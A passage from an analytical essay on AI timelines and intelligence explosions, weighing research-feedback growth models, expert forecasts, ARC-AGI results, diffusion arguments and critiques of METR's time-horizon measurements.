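If λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, doubling the research effort multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.8, or 1.74, while the greater difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^0.5, or 1.41. Progress becomes 1.23 times as fast, so each doubling takes 0.81 times as long as the last. With the two values swapped, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month.

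| | λ = 0.8, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio λ/β | 1.6 | 0.625 |
| Second doubling | 0.81 months | 1.23 months |
| Fifth doubling | 0.44 months | 2.3 months |
| Tenth doubling | 0.15 months | 6.5 months |
| Total time for a thousandfold gain | 4.7 months | 30 months |
| Total time for a millionfold gain | 5.2 months | 23 years |

Progress can be fast for a while even when the ratio is below 1. Forethought calculates that with a ratio of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, AI software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. That is roughly as fast as frontier AI improves today with the help of growing compute, and the systems improving at that rate would already be able to do AI research.

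In the accelerating case, all the doublings together take 5.3 months, after which efficiency is infinite. Nobody expects this to happen. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) traces the result to the assumption that improvement is continuous. In practice, improvement comes in steps, because researchers have to design and train each new system. If every step takes at least some minimum time, efficiency can still grow faster than exponentially, but it cannot become infinite in a finite time. The tenth doubling in the table takes less than five days, while training a frontier model may take months. AI could keep up that pace only if each new model brought several doublings at once, or if better algorithms also shortened training.

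*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also points out that a model in which A stands for computational efficiency describes an "efficiency explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. Such a model shows how quickly the same computers could do more research of a given quality. Actual systems would probably become more intelligent as well, so the model may underestimate the change, but it doesn't measure how far they would surpass people.

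### Estimates of the ratio

Epoch AI's best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers record how much each change improves its play and how many tests they run. Epoch AI converted the improvements into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and used the number of tests as a measure of research effort. The estimated ratio is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is slightly below the threshold of 1, though the data do not rule out a value above it.

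For image recognition, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software, the central estimates are all above 1, but none is statistically distinguishable from 1. In each field, Epoch AI had only one figure for progress, an average growth rate over several years, which cannot show whether the formula fits. It also had to measure effort by counting the people who published papers. The model requires the efficiency of running AI researchers, but the image-recognition data measure the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement-learning data measure the amount of experience a program needs. For the whole US economy, the estimates are much lower, about 0.3.

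Davidson and Houlden start from a ratio of 1.4 for image recognition and adjust it for a future in which AI does the research.

| Adjustment | Ratio afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the initial training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers, on which easy improvements are waiting | 1.7 |
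| Improvements get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

The result is close to the starting estimate only because large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel. For the first adjustment, experiments on small models suggested multiplying by 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, so they used 2. If they had used 1.7 and changed nothing else, the final ratio would have been 1.0, exactly at the threshold. Their range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, and they put the chance that progress would speed up at about 60 percent.

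A more basic difficulty is that research staff and computing power have grown together, so the record does not show which of them caused the progress. Suppose algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient in a year while a company doubles its research staff. That is 1.8 doublings of efficiency for one doubling of staff, well above the threshold of 1. But if half of the gain came from having more compute for experiments, staff accounts for only 0.9 doublings. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates that allowing for compute cuts the ratio about threefold, to below 1. It proposes giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets, which would separate the effect of compute from that of staff.

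### How much faster progress would become

Davidson and Houlden also simulated what would happen after AI took over all AI research. They imagined a company replacing each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. In their version of the model, having 30 times as many researchers makes software progress 2.8 times as fast, and thinking 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast. Speed helps more because a faster researcher does not duplicate anyone's work. Together the two changes make progress about 15 times as fast. For the simulation, they used a range from 2 to 32, with a median of 8. They set the median below 15 partly because less capable AI would already have found the easiest improvements.

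They estimated about a 60 percent chance that at least three years of AI progress at recent rates would take place within one year if compute were held constant. They put the chance of ten years of progress within one year at about 20 percent. Three years of progress corresponds to a thousandfold increase in effective compute.

With Davidson and Houlden's median figures, most of this speed comes from the initial jump and little from the feedback loop. At a ratio of 1.2, each doubling takes only about 3 percent less time than the last. They also assume that the ratio falls steadily to zero as software approaches the limit of what is possible, so it drops below 1 once software is a sixth of the way there. By contrast, even with no further acceleration, software that improves eight times as fast makes eight years of software progress in one year. They attribute half of past AI progress to software,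 so this counts as four years of progress overall. The uncertain ratio therefore affects whether progress would become extreme more than whether it would be fast.

### Room above the human brain

Other arguments that AI will pass human level quickly do not depend on any growth rate. The simplest is that human intelligence is unlikely to be close to the maximum. The brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and its neurons are far slower than computer chips. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AI systems working together. They list several advantages that grow as computers improve. An AI can read several books in seconds and hold far more in working memory than a person can. Developers can copy it together with everything it has learned, whereas a surgeon with 20 years' practice has to train each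 new surgeon from the beginning. Many copies can also learn directly from one another's experience.

Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate how much more efficient learning could become. They assume that the first AI able to take over AI research will need about 10^28 FLOP of training, compared with about 10^24 for a human lifetime, so just matching human efficiency would be a 10,000-fold improvement. Learning more efficiently than the brain also seems possible. The brain has about 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data by the age of 30, counting one piece a second. Language models learn most efficiently from about 20 pieces of data per parameter. By that standard, the brain receives less than a millionth of the ideal amount of data for its size, so a smaller network trained on more data might match it using far less compute. People also spend much of their lives learning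 things unrelated to their work.

With all such factors included, Davidson and Houlden put the limit at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first AI that can do all AI research. They describe much of this estimate as guesswork, and nobody knows whether rules for training language models apply to brains. Even a reliable estimate of the limit would not show how long AI would take to reach it.

The ability to copy a model is a more direct reason to expect rapid change. A company that has just trained a model can use the same computers to run a huge number of copies, because running a model takes far less compute than training it. Forethought estimates that the number was probably hundreds of thousands for a frontier model in 2025, and expects it to reach many millions within a few years. The number rises because developers use extra compute both to enlarge the model and to train it on more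 data. With 100 times as much training compute, the best model is about ten times as large. Each copy then needs about ten times as much compute to run, but the company has 100 times as much, so it can run about ten times as many copies.

This fills the gap in Good's argument, because AI that is no better than a person could still add the equivalent of millions of researchers. The number may be much lower at first. Forethought acknowledges that the first AI to match experts might need thousands of seconds of thought to equal one second of theirs. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Falling costs would raise that number over time, but the change would then be more gradual.

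### A new algorithm

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, argues that machines could pass human level suddenly without any feedback loop. In *Foom & Doom* (2025) he proposes that the human cortex runs a fairly simple general-purpose learning algorithm that nobody has yet worked out. His reasons include that the cortex has a similar structure across regions that do very different things, and that people can master subjects, such as spaceflight, that evolution could not have prepared them for. He expects large language models to fall short of human-level machine intelligence, and a different, more brain-like kind of AI to reach and pass it.

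The change would be sudden because such an algorithm may do little of interest until its parts work together. Until then, it would look like one of many unsuccessful research projects. Byrnes guesses that once it does anything impressive, getting to superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further work. Trends in test scores would not predict the change, because the scores would all come from a different kind of model.

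Byrnes also expects it to need little compute, because a person learns everything they know with one brain in one lifetime. The training run for Grok 4 used about 500 times the 10^24 FLOP estimated for a human lifetime. If he is right, the necessary hardware has been available for years, many small organisations could afford it, and a shortage of compute would not slow the transition.

The history of machine learning gives some reason for doubt. New methods have usually worked poorly at first and improved over years, as many researchers refined them and trained larger models. Evolution has also shaped the structure of the newborn brain, and nobody knows how much of human learning depends on that structure. If much of it does, engineers may need far more than 30 person-years to find a substitute.

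Language models have also advanced far without a brain-like algorithm. Genewein and colleagues cite a proof that AI produced for a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Results like this weaken the claim that high-quality research requires a new kind of AI. They do not show that a much more efficient algorithm is impossible, and Byrnes's scenario could still occur after language models had reached human level by a less efficient route. No date follows from the argument, because nobody can measure how close researchers are to an algorithm they have not found.

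### Good ideas get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the assumption that self-improvement would keep accelerating. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that those who expect machines to quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people have not adequately supported their assumptions about growth. One of his main objections is that researchers find the easy ideas first. The economist Nicholas Bloom and co-workers found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. If AI research follows the same pattern, each improvement will take more work than the last.

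The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper reports Thorstad's replies to two earlier defences of the idea. He argues that Chalmers confused intelligence with the ability to design AI, although a machine could become much better at designing AI without its general intelligence increasing as much. Bostrom gave many examples of how AI might improve rapidly, but Thorstad thinks most of them only describe rapid improvement and give no evidence that it will happen.

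Defenders of the growth model accept that ideas get harder to find, which β represents. They argue that the number of AI researchers would also grow, and that progress speeds up if this growth more than makes up for the difficulty. In Thorstad's own example, the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings, while chip density doubled about 21 times over the same four decades. In the model this gives a ratio of about 5, far above the threshold. If better chips had automatically supplied the researchers for the next improvement, progress would have accelerated despite the growing difficulty. But chips also depended on ever more expensive factories, so researchers alone do not account for all 21 doublings.

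Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in fields such as chess. Whether the gains are linear depends on the scale. Chess players use Elo ratings, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, the odds of beating an opponent. A gain of 400 points multiplies those odds by ten, so a program that gains 400 points every few years improves linearly in its rating but exponentially in its odds. Nobody has shown which scale is closer to a measure of intelligence. This greatly weakens Thorstad's example, but it also means that supporters cannot establish exponential growth in intelligence by choosing a convenient scale.

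*Rebooting the Singularity*, a 2025 paper by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, replies to Thorstad and other sceptics with philosophical arguments and evidence from machine learning. It concludes that the hypothesis still deserves serious attention, which is weaker than claiming that an intelligence explosion is likely. That is about as much as the evidence supports, because estimates of the ratio are so uncertain. Thorstad's objection remains strongest against forecasts of long explosions, since the ratio would have to stay above 1 while AI became thousands or millions of times as efficient. No field has data on machines doing research under those conditions, and even Davidson and Houlden assume that the ratio will fall.

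### Growth in total research effort

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a related argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), but theirs does not require AI to improve itself. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. They estimate that the amount of thinking AI systems can do grows about 25-fold a year, as developers train larger models, run more copies and improve algorithms. A 25-fold increase is growth of 2,400 percent, compared with 4 or 5 percent for people, so they claim that AI's research effort grows more than 500 times as fast.

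Suppose AI now does one thousandth as much research as people do. If human effort grows 4 percent a year and AI effort grows 25-fold a year, total effort rises by about 6 percent in the first year, 60 percent in the second, and almost tenfold in the third. The change looks abrupt even though both growth rates are constant, because AI's share is too small to matter until shortly before it overtakes the human share. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that the world might make a century's worth of technological progress in a decade.

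Critics correctly object that the comparison credits AI with better computers and software but ignores how the same improvements help human researchers. Including that help makes little difference in this example. If better tools raised each person's output by 10 percent a year, AI would overtake people about a month later.

A more serious problem is that the 25-fold rate may not last. Its components depend on one another, since investors would probably buy fewer chips if algorithms stopped improving. If growth slowed to threefold a year, AI would take about six and a half years to catch up instead of just over two. Defenders answer that training compute has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2017, when researchers introduced the design behind today's language models, and that new sources of progress have often replaced exhausted ones. That history is a reason to give further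 growth a substantial probability, but it does not identify the next source of progress.

The argument also counts AI thinking as research effort before AI can do all of a researcher's work. If AI instantly did a fifth of that work but none of the rest, the researcher's output would rise by only 25 percent, however many copies were running. MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim applies only if AI reaches rough parity with people as a contributor to research, and they do not argue that this will happen by 2030. Growth in compute makes the consequences of parity large and sudden, but forecasting when AI will reach parity requires separate evidence.

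## The view that neither trends nor mechanisms show rapid arrival

Sceptics of rapid arrival make different arguments. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series of benchmarks, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus have argued that current methods lack abilities that more compute will not supply. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even very capable AI will change the world slowly, because people take a long time to adopt new technology. Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, reasons from mechanisms, as many people who expect rapid arrival do, but reaches later dates. Evidence against one of these arguments may not weaken the others. For example, a model that learned new skills as easily as a person would be evidence against Chollet's and Marcus's argument, but hospitals would still take as long to adopt it.

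### Handling novelty

A model trained on much of the internet can often answer a question because its training data included many similar ones. Its score may therefore reflect the breadth of its training and be a poor guide to how it would handle a problem unlike any in that data. As models get larger and are trained on more data, more problems resemble ones in their training. If models don't also get better at unfamiliar problems, scores could rise for years while machines get little closer to doing jobs that regularly involve new situations.

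*Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76 percent of the 475 AI researchers the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed in March 2025 thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They pointed to diminishing returns from better hardware and from high-quality training data. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that text alone cannot teach a machine how the physical world works.

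Chollet designed ARC-AGI to test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. The first version consists of small visual puzzles, each with its own rule, that most people find easy. Chollet noted that OpenAI's GPT models had improved from 0 percent in 2020 to only 5 percent in 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024). Over the same period, the best scores on the knowledge test MMLU had almost doubled. In 2024, Chollet said that OpenAI had set progress towards AGI back by five to ten years (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). He thought the industry had put too much effort into language models.

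In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 percent on the ARC puzzles, or 87.5 percent with 172 times as much compute. Chollet called this a surprising and important jump and wrote that everyone would have to update their intuitions about AI. But in 2025, according to the AI news site The Decoder, he argued that making models bigger no longer advanced intelligence, since the very large GPT-4.5 still did far worse than people on ARC. He credited the progress on these puzzles to test-time adaptation, in which a system adjusts itself to each new problem as it works.

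ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, then made them harder. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 15,154 entries in a public contest scored 24 percent on the second version. The third version, which the foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of simple games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan a way to win. People can solve every game, but in spring 2026 the best language models could solve almost none. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 recorded attempts for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* and found that models often understood the immediate effect of a move but misunderstood how the game as a whole worked.

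By September, scores had risen enormously.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with ARC Prize's standard software | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's software | 99.9% |

Astra's two scores come from the same model running in different harnesses, the software that controls what a model remembers and which tools it can use. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 percent in that harness, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

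In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. OpenAI's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long sessions. With OpenAI's harness, Astra scored 96.7 percent even at the lowest reasoning setting. Much of its shortfall in the standard harness therefore came from losing track of earlier work, which better software could fix without a new kind of model.

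One explicit prediction failed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says the foundation had expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it won. The human baseline was the median number of moves among people who finished each level, drawn from tests of about 500 members of the public. With OpenAI's harness, Astra beat that baseline on 96 percent of levels and used about half as many moves on average. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet now thinks progress is twice as fast as he had expected and has brought his AGI forecast forward.

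ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations, and they are abstract, so success at them is little evidence against LeCun's point about the physical world. But language models failed the first ARC-AGI test for more than four years and the third for only about half a year, so there is now less reason to expect a harder test of novelty to stay unsolved for long.

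Marcus thinks the same results support his own position. For nearly a decade he has argued that AI needs symbolic world models, explicit descriptions of objects and rules that a system can reason about. While playing, Astra kept notes of this kind in a compact notation it had devised. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he called the model a genuine advance and the notes an extraordinary vindication. He thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. At the end of 2024, he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage bet on ten tasks, and in September 2026 he knew of no AI that had succeeded at any of them.

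If Marcus is right about symbolic models, his argument gives little support to a late date, because a system with at least some of the essential ability that had been missing appeared within a few years. The AAAI result also gives little support to a late date. The 76 percent may have been right that scaling up the approaches of early 2025 would not produce AGI, but we can't tell from that figure how long they thought it would take to find a better approach. Companies have since shifted to reinforcement learning, which goes beyond scaling up those approaches.

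### Learning on the job

People get better at a job over months by remembering corrections and noticing what works. A language model's parameters stay fixed once training ends, so it carries over little from one task to the next beyond its notes. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spent about a year and a half arguing that this limitation would keep AI from replacing most workers. He still thinks so in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), where he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor.

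Patel nevertheless expects rapid arrival. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he wrote that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030 and possibly in 2027. AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check the results, and he believes this is possible for much of AI research. A program can measure how well a new model predicts unseen text, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. AI could therefore become excellent at AI research while remaining a poor video editor, and then discover the learning methods it lacks. Patel expects this to produce as much progress in a single year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6.

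A reader, Cindy Wu, objected that choosing what to measure takes most of the effort, and that an AI that optimises a poor measure will raise its score without gaining the intended ability. Patel answered that real advances show up on many measures at once. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, for translation, but it also worked for predicting text and generating images. Developers first refined reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and the same methods later proved useful in other fields.

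These examples show that advances can spread well beyond the problem they were made for. They are weaker evidence that AI could solve learning on the job in this way, because measuring whether a system improves over six months in a job takes six months, unless a shorter test predicts the result. Patel's test of mastering an unfamiliar video game in an afternoon is shorter, but it may require different abilities from improving at a job over half a year. Today's models' inability to learn on the job is therefore still a good reason to doubt that they could do most jobs. It delays human-level machine intelligence for long only if AI also needs to learn on the job to do AI research.

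### Ability and adoption

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but which it still classes as normal technologies. Its argument does not depend on AI lacking any particular ability. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, sets out the argument's three stages: creating a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool with it is innovation, and persuading law firms everywhere to use the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor place most recent advances in AI under invention.

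Each stage has its own speed. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that in safety-critical work, diffusion lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators change slowly. They also argue that benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning they don't measure what people take them to measure. A benchmark tracks progress in methods, and a better method may not make a useful product. In slides on the essay, Narayanan further divides diffusion into early adoption, when individuals start using a product, and adaptation, when people change what they do because of it.

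The argument that adoption will be slow is mainly about the consequences of human-level machine intelligence. Machines could reach human level in 2028 and still take decades to change most workplaces. The AI researchers polled in 2023 seem to have expected such a delay, since they predicted that labour would be fully automated about 70 years after machines could outperform people at every task. Slow adoption would delay human-level machine intelligence itself only if AI had to learn essential skills in ordinary workplaces, or if disappointing sales reduced funding for training.

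Slow adoption in the wider economy would do little to slow AI research, because the companies that build the models can use them immediately. Lambert (2026) writes in *Where I stand on RSI* that the few organisations now running thousands of AI agents at once to improve their own work are the leading AI companies. Recursive self-improvement could begin in two or three companies before the rest of the economy had adopted the models.

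Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* in September 2025. They found it strange that interest in their earlier essay had surged after GPT-5 disappointed many people. If one product can change someone's view of where AI is heading, they asked, how reliable was that person's evidence? By the same reasoning, their readers should not abandon the thesis because of GPT-6 Astra. This is sensible advice about single releases, but it makes the thesis hard to test with news about models. They acknowledge that opposing worldviews can each seem obviously true to the people who hold them.

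The speed of adoption is a better test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, and so far it counts against them. Researchers at Epoch AI describe the diffusion of AI as extraordinarily fast and say that the expected roadblocks have not appeared. The AI companies' fast-growing revenue also suggests rapid adoption, but it shows how much customers buy and is weaker evidence of whether they have reorganised their work, the stage that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take longest. The evidence from workplaces is more mixed.

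*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it has no bearing on how quickly firms adopt AI. A stronger reply is that a machine able to do any intellectual job, unlike electricity, could do much of the work of adapting firms to use it. Regulation and public mistrust would still delay adoption, so the comparison with electricity is most useful for AI that falls short of human level.

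### Late dates from mechanisms

In 2025, Erdil doubted that AI would quickly gain the abilities it still lacked. In a conversation published by Epoch AI, he and his colleague Matthew Barnett discussed when the US economy would grow by more than 5 percent a year, which they took as a sign of widespread AGI. Barnett expected this between about 2035 and 2040, and Erdil between about 2055 and 2060. Barnett remarked that he differed about as much from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose dates were roughly a third as far away as Barnett's.

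Erdil relied on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. Evolution has refined movement, perception and the pursuit of goals for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have done mathematics for only a few thousand. The older abilities feel effortless, but their long history suggests they are far more complex than mathematics. On this view, AI's rapid gains in mathematics and programming are a poor guide to how soon it will handle routine physical work or act sensibly over long periods.

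Erdil's date also depended on a demanding threshold. In a 2025 interview, Patel asked him why full automation of remote work would take another 30 years after such rapid progress, and Erdil specified that he meant literally everything a remote worker does. His colleague Tamay Besiroglu, using the same standard, expected full automation only about five years sooner. A system that could do 95 percent of remote work would not meet that standard, though it might already have transformed the economy.

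Erdil has since moved his forecast much earlier. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives a median of 2040 for full automation. His expected wait has fallen from about 30 years to 14 in little more than a year and a half. He predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online store for computer games, and robots will do simple physical tasks such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. Long games and laundry require abilities that his 2025 argument placed far in the future. He seems to have been right that these abilities would come later than mathematics, but he now expects a much shorter delay.

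Erdil now disagrees with Kokotajlo mainly about self-improvement. Erdil gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that, within three years, AI will improve its own software so effectively that progress accelerates enormously on a fixed stock of chips. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil, like Thorstad, thinks there is insufficient evidence for such a strong feedback loop. Existing estimates of the loop's strength support that caution, since they fall on both sides of the level needed for acceleration.

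Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree less than it seems, because an explosion requires AI to automate the research and progress to then accelerate sharply. For illustration, a 40 percent chance of each step gives a 16 percent chance of both, which is within Erdil's range, while a 75 percent chance of each gives 56 percent, which is within Kokotajlo's. Both agree that even the lower probability is high enough to require a serious plan. Erdil's median of 2040 is therefore a forecast of slow arrival only in the sense that he thinks the fast outcome is less likely than not.

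### The outside view

An outside view ignores the details of a case and starts from the record of similar cases, or from what markets and experienced forecasters expect. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, an essay written soon after METR introduced its time horizons, argues that an outside view does not favour AGI arriving before 2030. If investors expected AGI by then, interest rates would be very high, because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. Confident predictions that AGI was near have failed since the 1960s. Experts gave dates closer to 2050, as did superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events. The essay suggests that people may have relied on METR's graph because the other indicators pointed to later arrival.

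The essay then argued that the graph does not show arrival before 2030 either. The graph had few data points, and its trend reached a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. Inventing an important idea takes at least a month and perhaps as long as a doctorate, so the author took the graph to suggest human-level AI between the middle of 2030 and 2040. The author also objected to mixing reasoning models with earlier ones, whose horizons seemed to have levelled off at a few minutes. Forecasters who expected AI coding assistants to steepen the trend were, in the author's view, no longer extrapolating, and any help from those assistants should already have been visible in the data.

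Readers replied that the essay was inconsistent because it dismissed a graph for having too few points but relied on interest rates, which depend on many things besides AI. One reader pointed out that the investors who set prices mostly don't think about AGI. The author agreed that neither source was reliable and said interest rates were only an example of a baseline.

The author also said that new insights produced by AI, or METR's trend holding up, would be persuasive. Both have since happened. AI has proved new theorems, and time horizons have grown faster than the original trend. In 2026 the author wrote "It looks like I was wrong!" in a note added at the top.

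The newer data bring the date forward even under the essay's strict threshold of a doctorate. If a doctorate takes four working years, or 8,000 hours, it is 5.6 doublings beyond a working month. At seven months per doubling, using that threshold instead of a month moves METR's original central date from mid-2029 to late 2032. In November 2026, METR found a horizon of about 40 hours, which is 7.6 doublings short of 8,000. Horizons would reach 8,000 hours in early 2029 at the recent rate, or in spring 2031 at the old seven-month rate.

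Cautious forecasts are also a weaker argument against rapid arrival than they used to be. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. The superforecasters' dates for human-level machine intelligence could still be right, since a forecaster can misjudge the next 18 months and be correct about the next 20 years. But their record over those 18 months gives little reason to prefer their later dates.

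Lambert remembers loud debates in 2023 and 2024 about AI risks that did not arrive when predicted, and he thinks the competitive culture of San Francisco's AI companies amplifies every concern. Someone inside such a company may know the latest models well and still be surrounded by people who reinforce one another's expectations. This is a reason to give less weight to the number of insiders who have recently shortened their forecasts, but a weaker reason to discount the changes of mind by Chollet, Erdil and the essay's author, who had publicly argued against short timelines.

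## Do test results carry over to real work?

Forecasts from test results assume that models get better at real work as they get better at test tasks. METR's time horizon is the best measure for checking this assumption, because critics have examined it most closely and AI companies have begun to publish comparable results from their own staff's work. METR may have mismeasured how well models do on its tasks, and even accurate results may be a poor guide to how well models do on other tasks.

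### Few long tasks and uncertain lengths

In 2025 the best models had horizons between one and four hours. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original set had only 14 tasks of that length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60 percent of the tasks that take people one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes, because it failed all six tasks that take two to four hours. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, and the essay suggests that Anthropic may have been wary of training the model to hack. If so, a safety policy on hacking shortened the model's measured horizon for software work in general. METR also publishes the topics of its tasks, so a developer could lengthen its model's horizon by training on those topics, deliberately or not.

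METR later enlarged the set, but then had too few longer tasks. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) noted that about 230 tasks had to cover everything from one second to more than 20 hours, and that none was longer than 30 hours. The choice of tasks alone often made a horizon estimate uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The error grows as models improve, because the estimate then depends on the handful of very long tasks they still fail. One of the method's inventors, writing for METR in January 2026, had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Running each model several times on every task helps little. In a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent if the attempts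 had been independent.

The November 2026 update added much longer tasks, but according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), their lengths are estimates. The older set already had this weakness. METR had no valid timings for 29 percent of its tasks, including most of the long ones, so experts estimated their lengths.

In late November ErnestScribbler worked out how much these uncertain lengths matter. Treating the human times as uncertain widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14 percent. METR ignores people's failed attempts, although a task probably takes longer than eight hours if someone gives up on it after eight. Counting those attempts lengthened the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. One variation changed horizons by a factor of 2.3, but even that changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent.

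If every task's length is wrong by the same factor, the trend line moves up or down but keeps the same slope. The date at which it reaches a given target shifts by the doubling time multiplied by the base-two logarithm of that factor. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which shifts the date by about four months at the recent rate of 3.6 months per doubling, or about eight months at the old rate of seven.

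An error that affects only long tasks is more serious. Suppose METR timed short tasks correctly but overestimated the length of its longest ones by a factor of two, which would add one false doubling. Horizons doubled 11.7 times between GPT-2 and o3, so removing one doubling would raise the long-run doubling time only from 207 days to 226. At the recent pace of one doubling every 110 days, horizons double 3.3 times in a year, and removing one would raise the doubling time for that year to about 157 days. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised this possibility about the apparent acceleration in 2025. The long-run trend is therefore much better established than the recent speed-up, on which the forecasts with the earliest dates depend.

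### Tasks that a program can mark

*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a 2025 essay, makes the more basic complaint that METR's tasks leave out what is often the hard part of research, which is working out what would count as a solution. METR had to settle that in advance to specify the tasks precisely enough for a program to mark the answers. The essay also argues that AI is unusually good at such tasks, since developers can train a model on anything a program can mark. The METR author largely agrees. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies build for training, and that is hard.

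Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR found that they were about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by looking at its screen, partly because models interpret images poorly. OpenAI tested models on freelance software jobs and found that the pay for a job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, did not predict whether a model could do it.

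Readers of *The “Length” of “Horizons”* replied that these points concern how capable models are at a given moment, not how fast they improve, and cited METR's finding of similar progress on messier tasks. Another reader answered that METR has no very messy tasks, so the finding is weak evidence about ordinary work.

Critics also dispute whether a longer horizon means a proportionally better model. One commenter on *How to game the METR plot* noted that Opus 4.5 passed about 75 percent of METR's tasks and o3 about 66 percent, yet Opus 4.5 had nearly three times the horizon. A METR employee explained that the tasks' lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a steady rise in the share of tasks passed becomes exponential growth in the horizon. The exponential trend appears whichever curve METR fits. The nine-point gain in tasks passed and the nearly threefold gain in horizon are both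 accurate, and which better describes the improvement depends on whether task length is the right unit.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that METR's method understates models' progress towards human level, because it requires the same success rate at every task length even though people also fail more often at long tasks. The essay compared models with people at each length and estimated that AI would reach human-level horizons in software during 2026. Results from real work later that year do not support this estimate.

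### Research tasks at OpenAI

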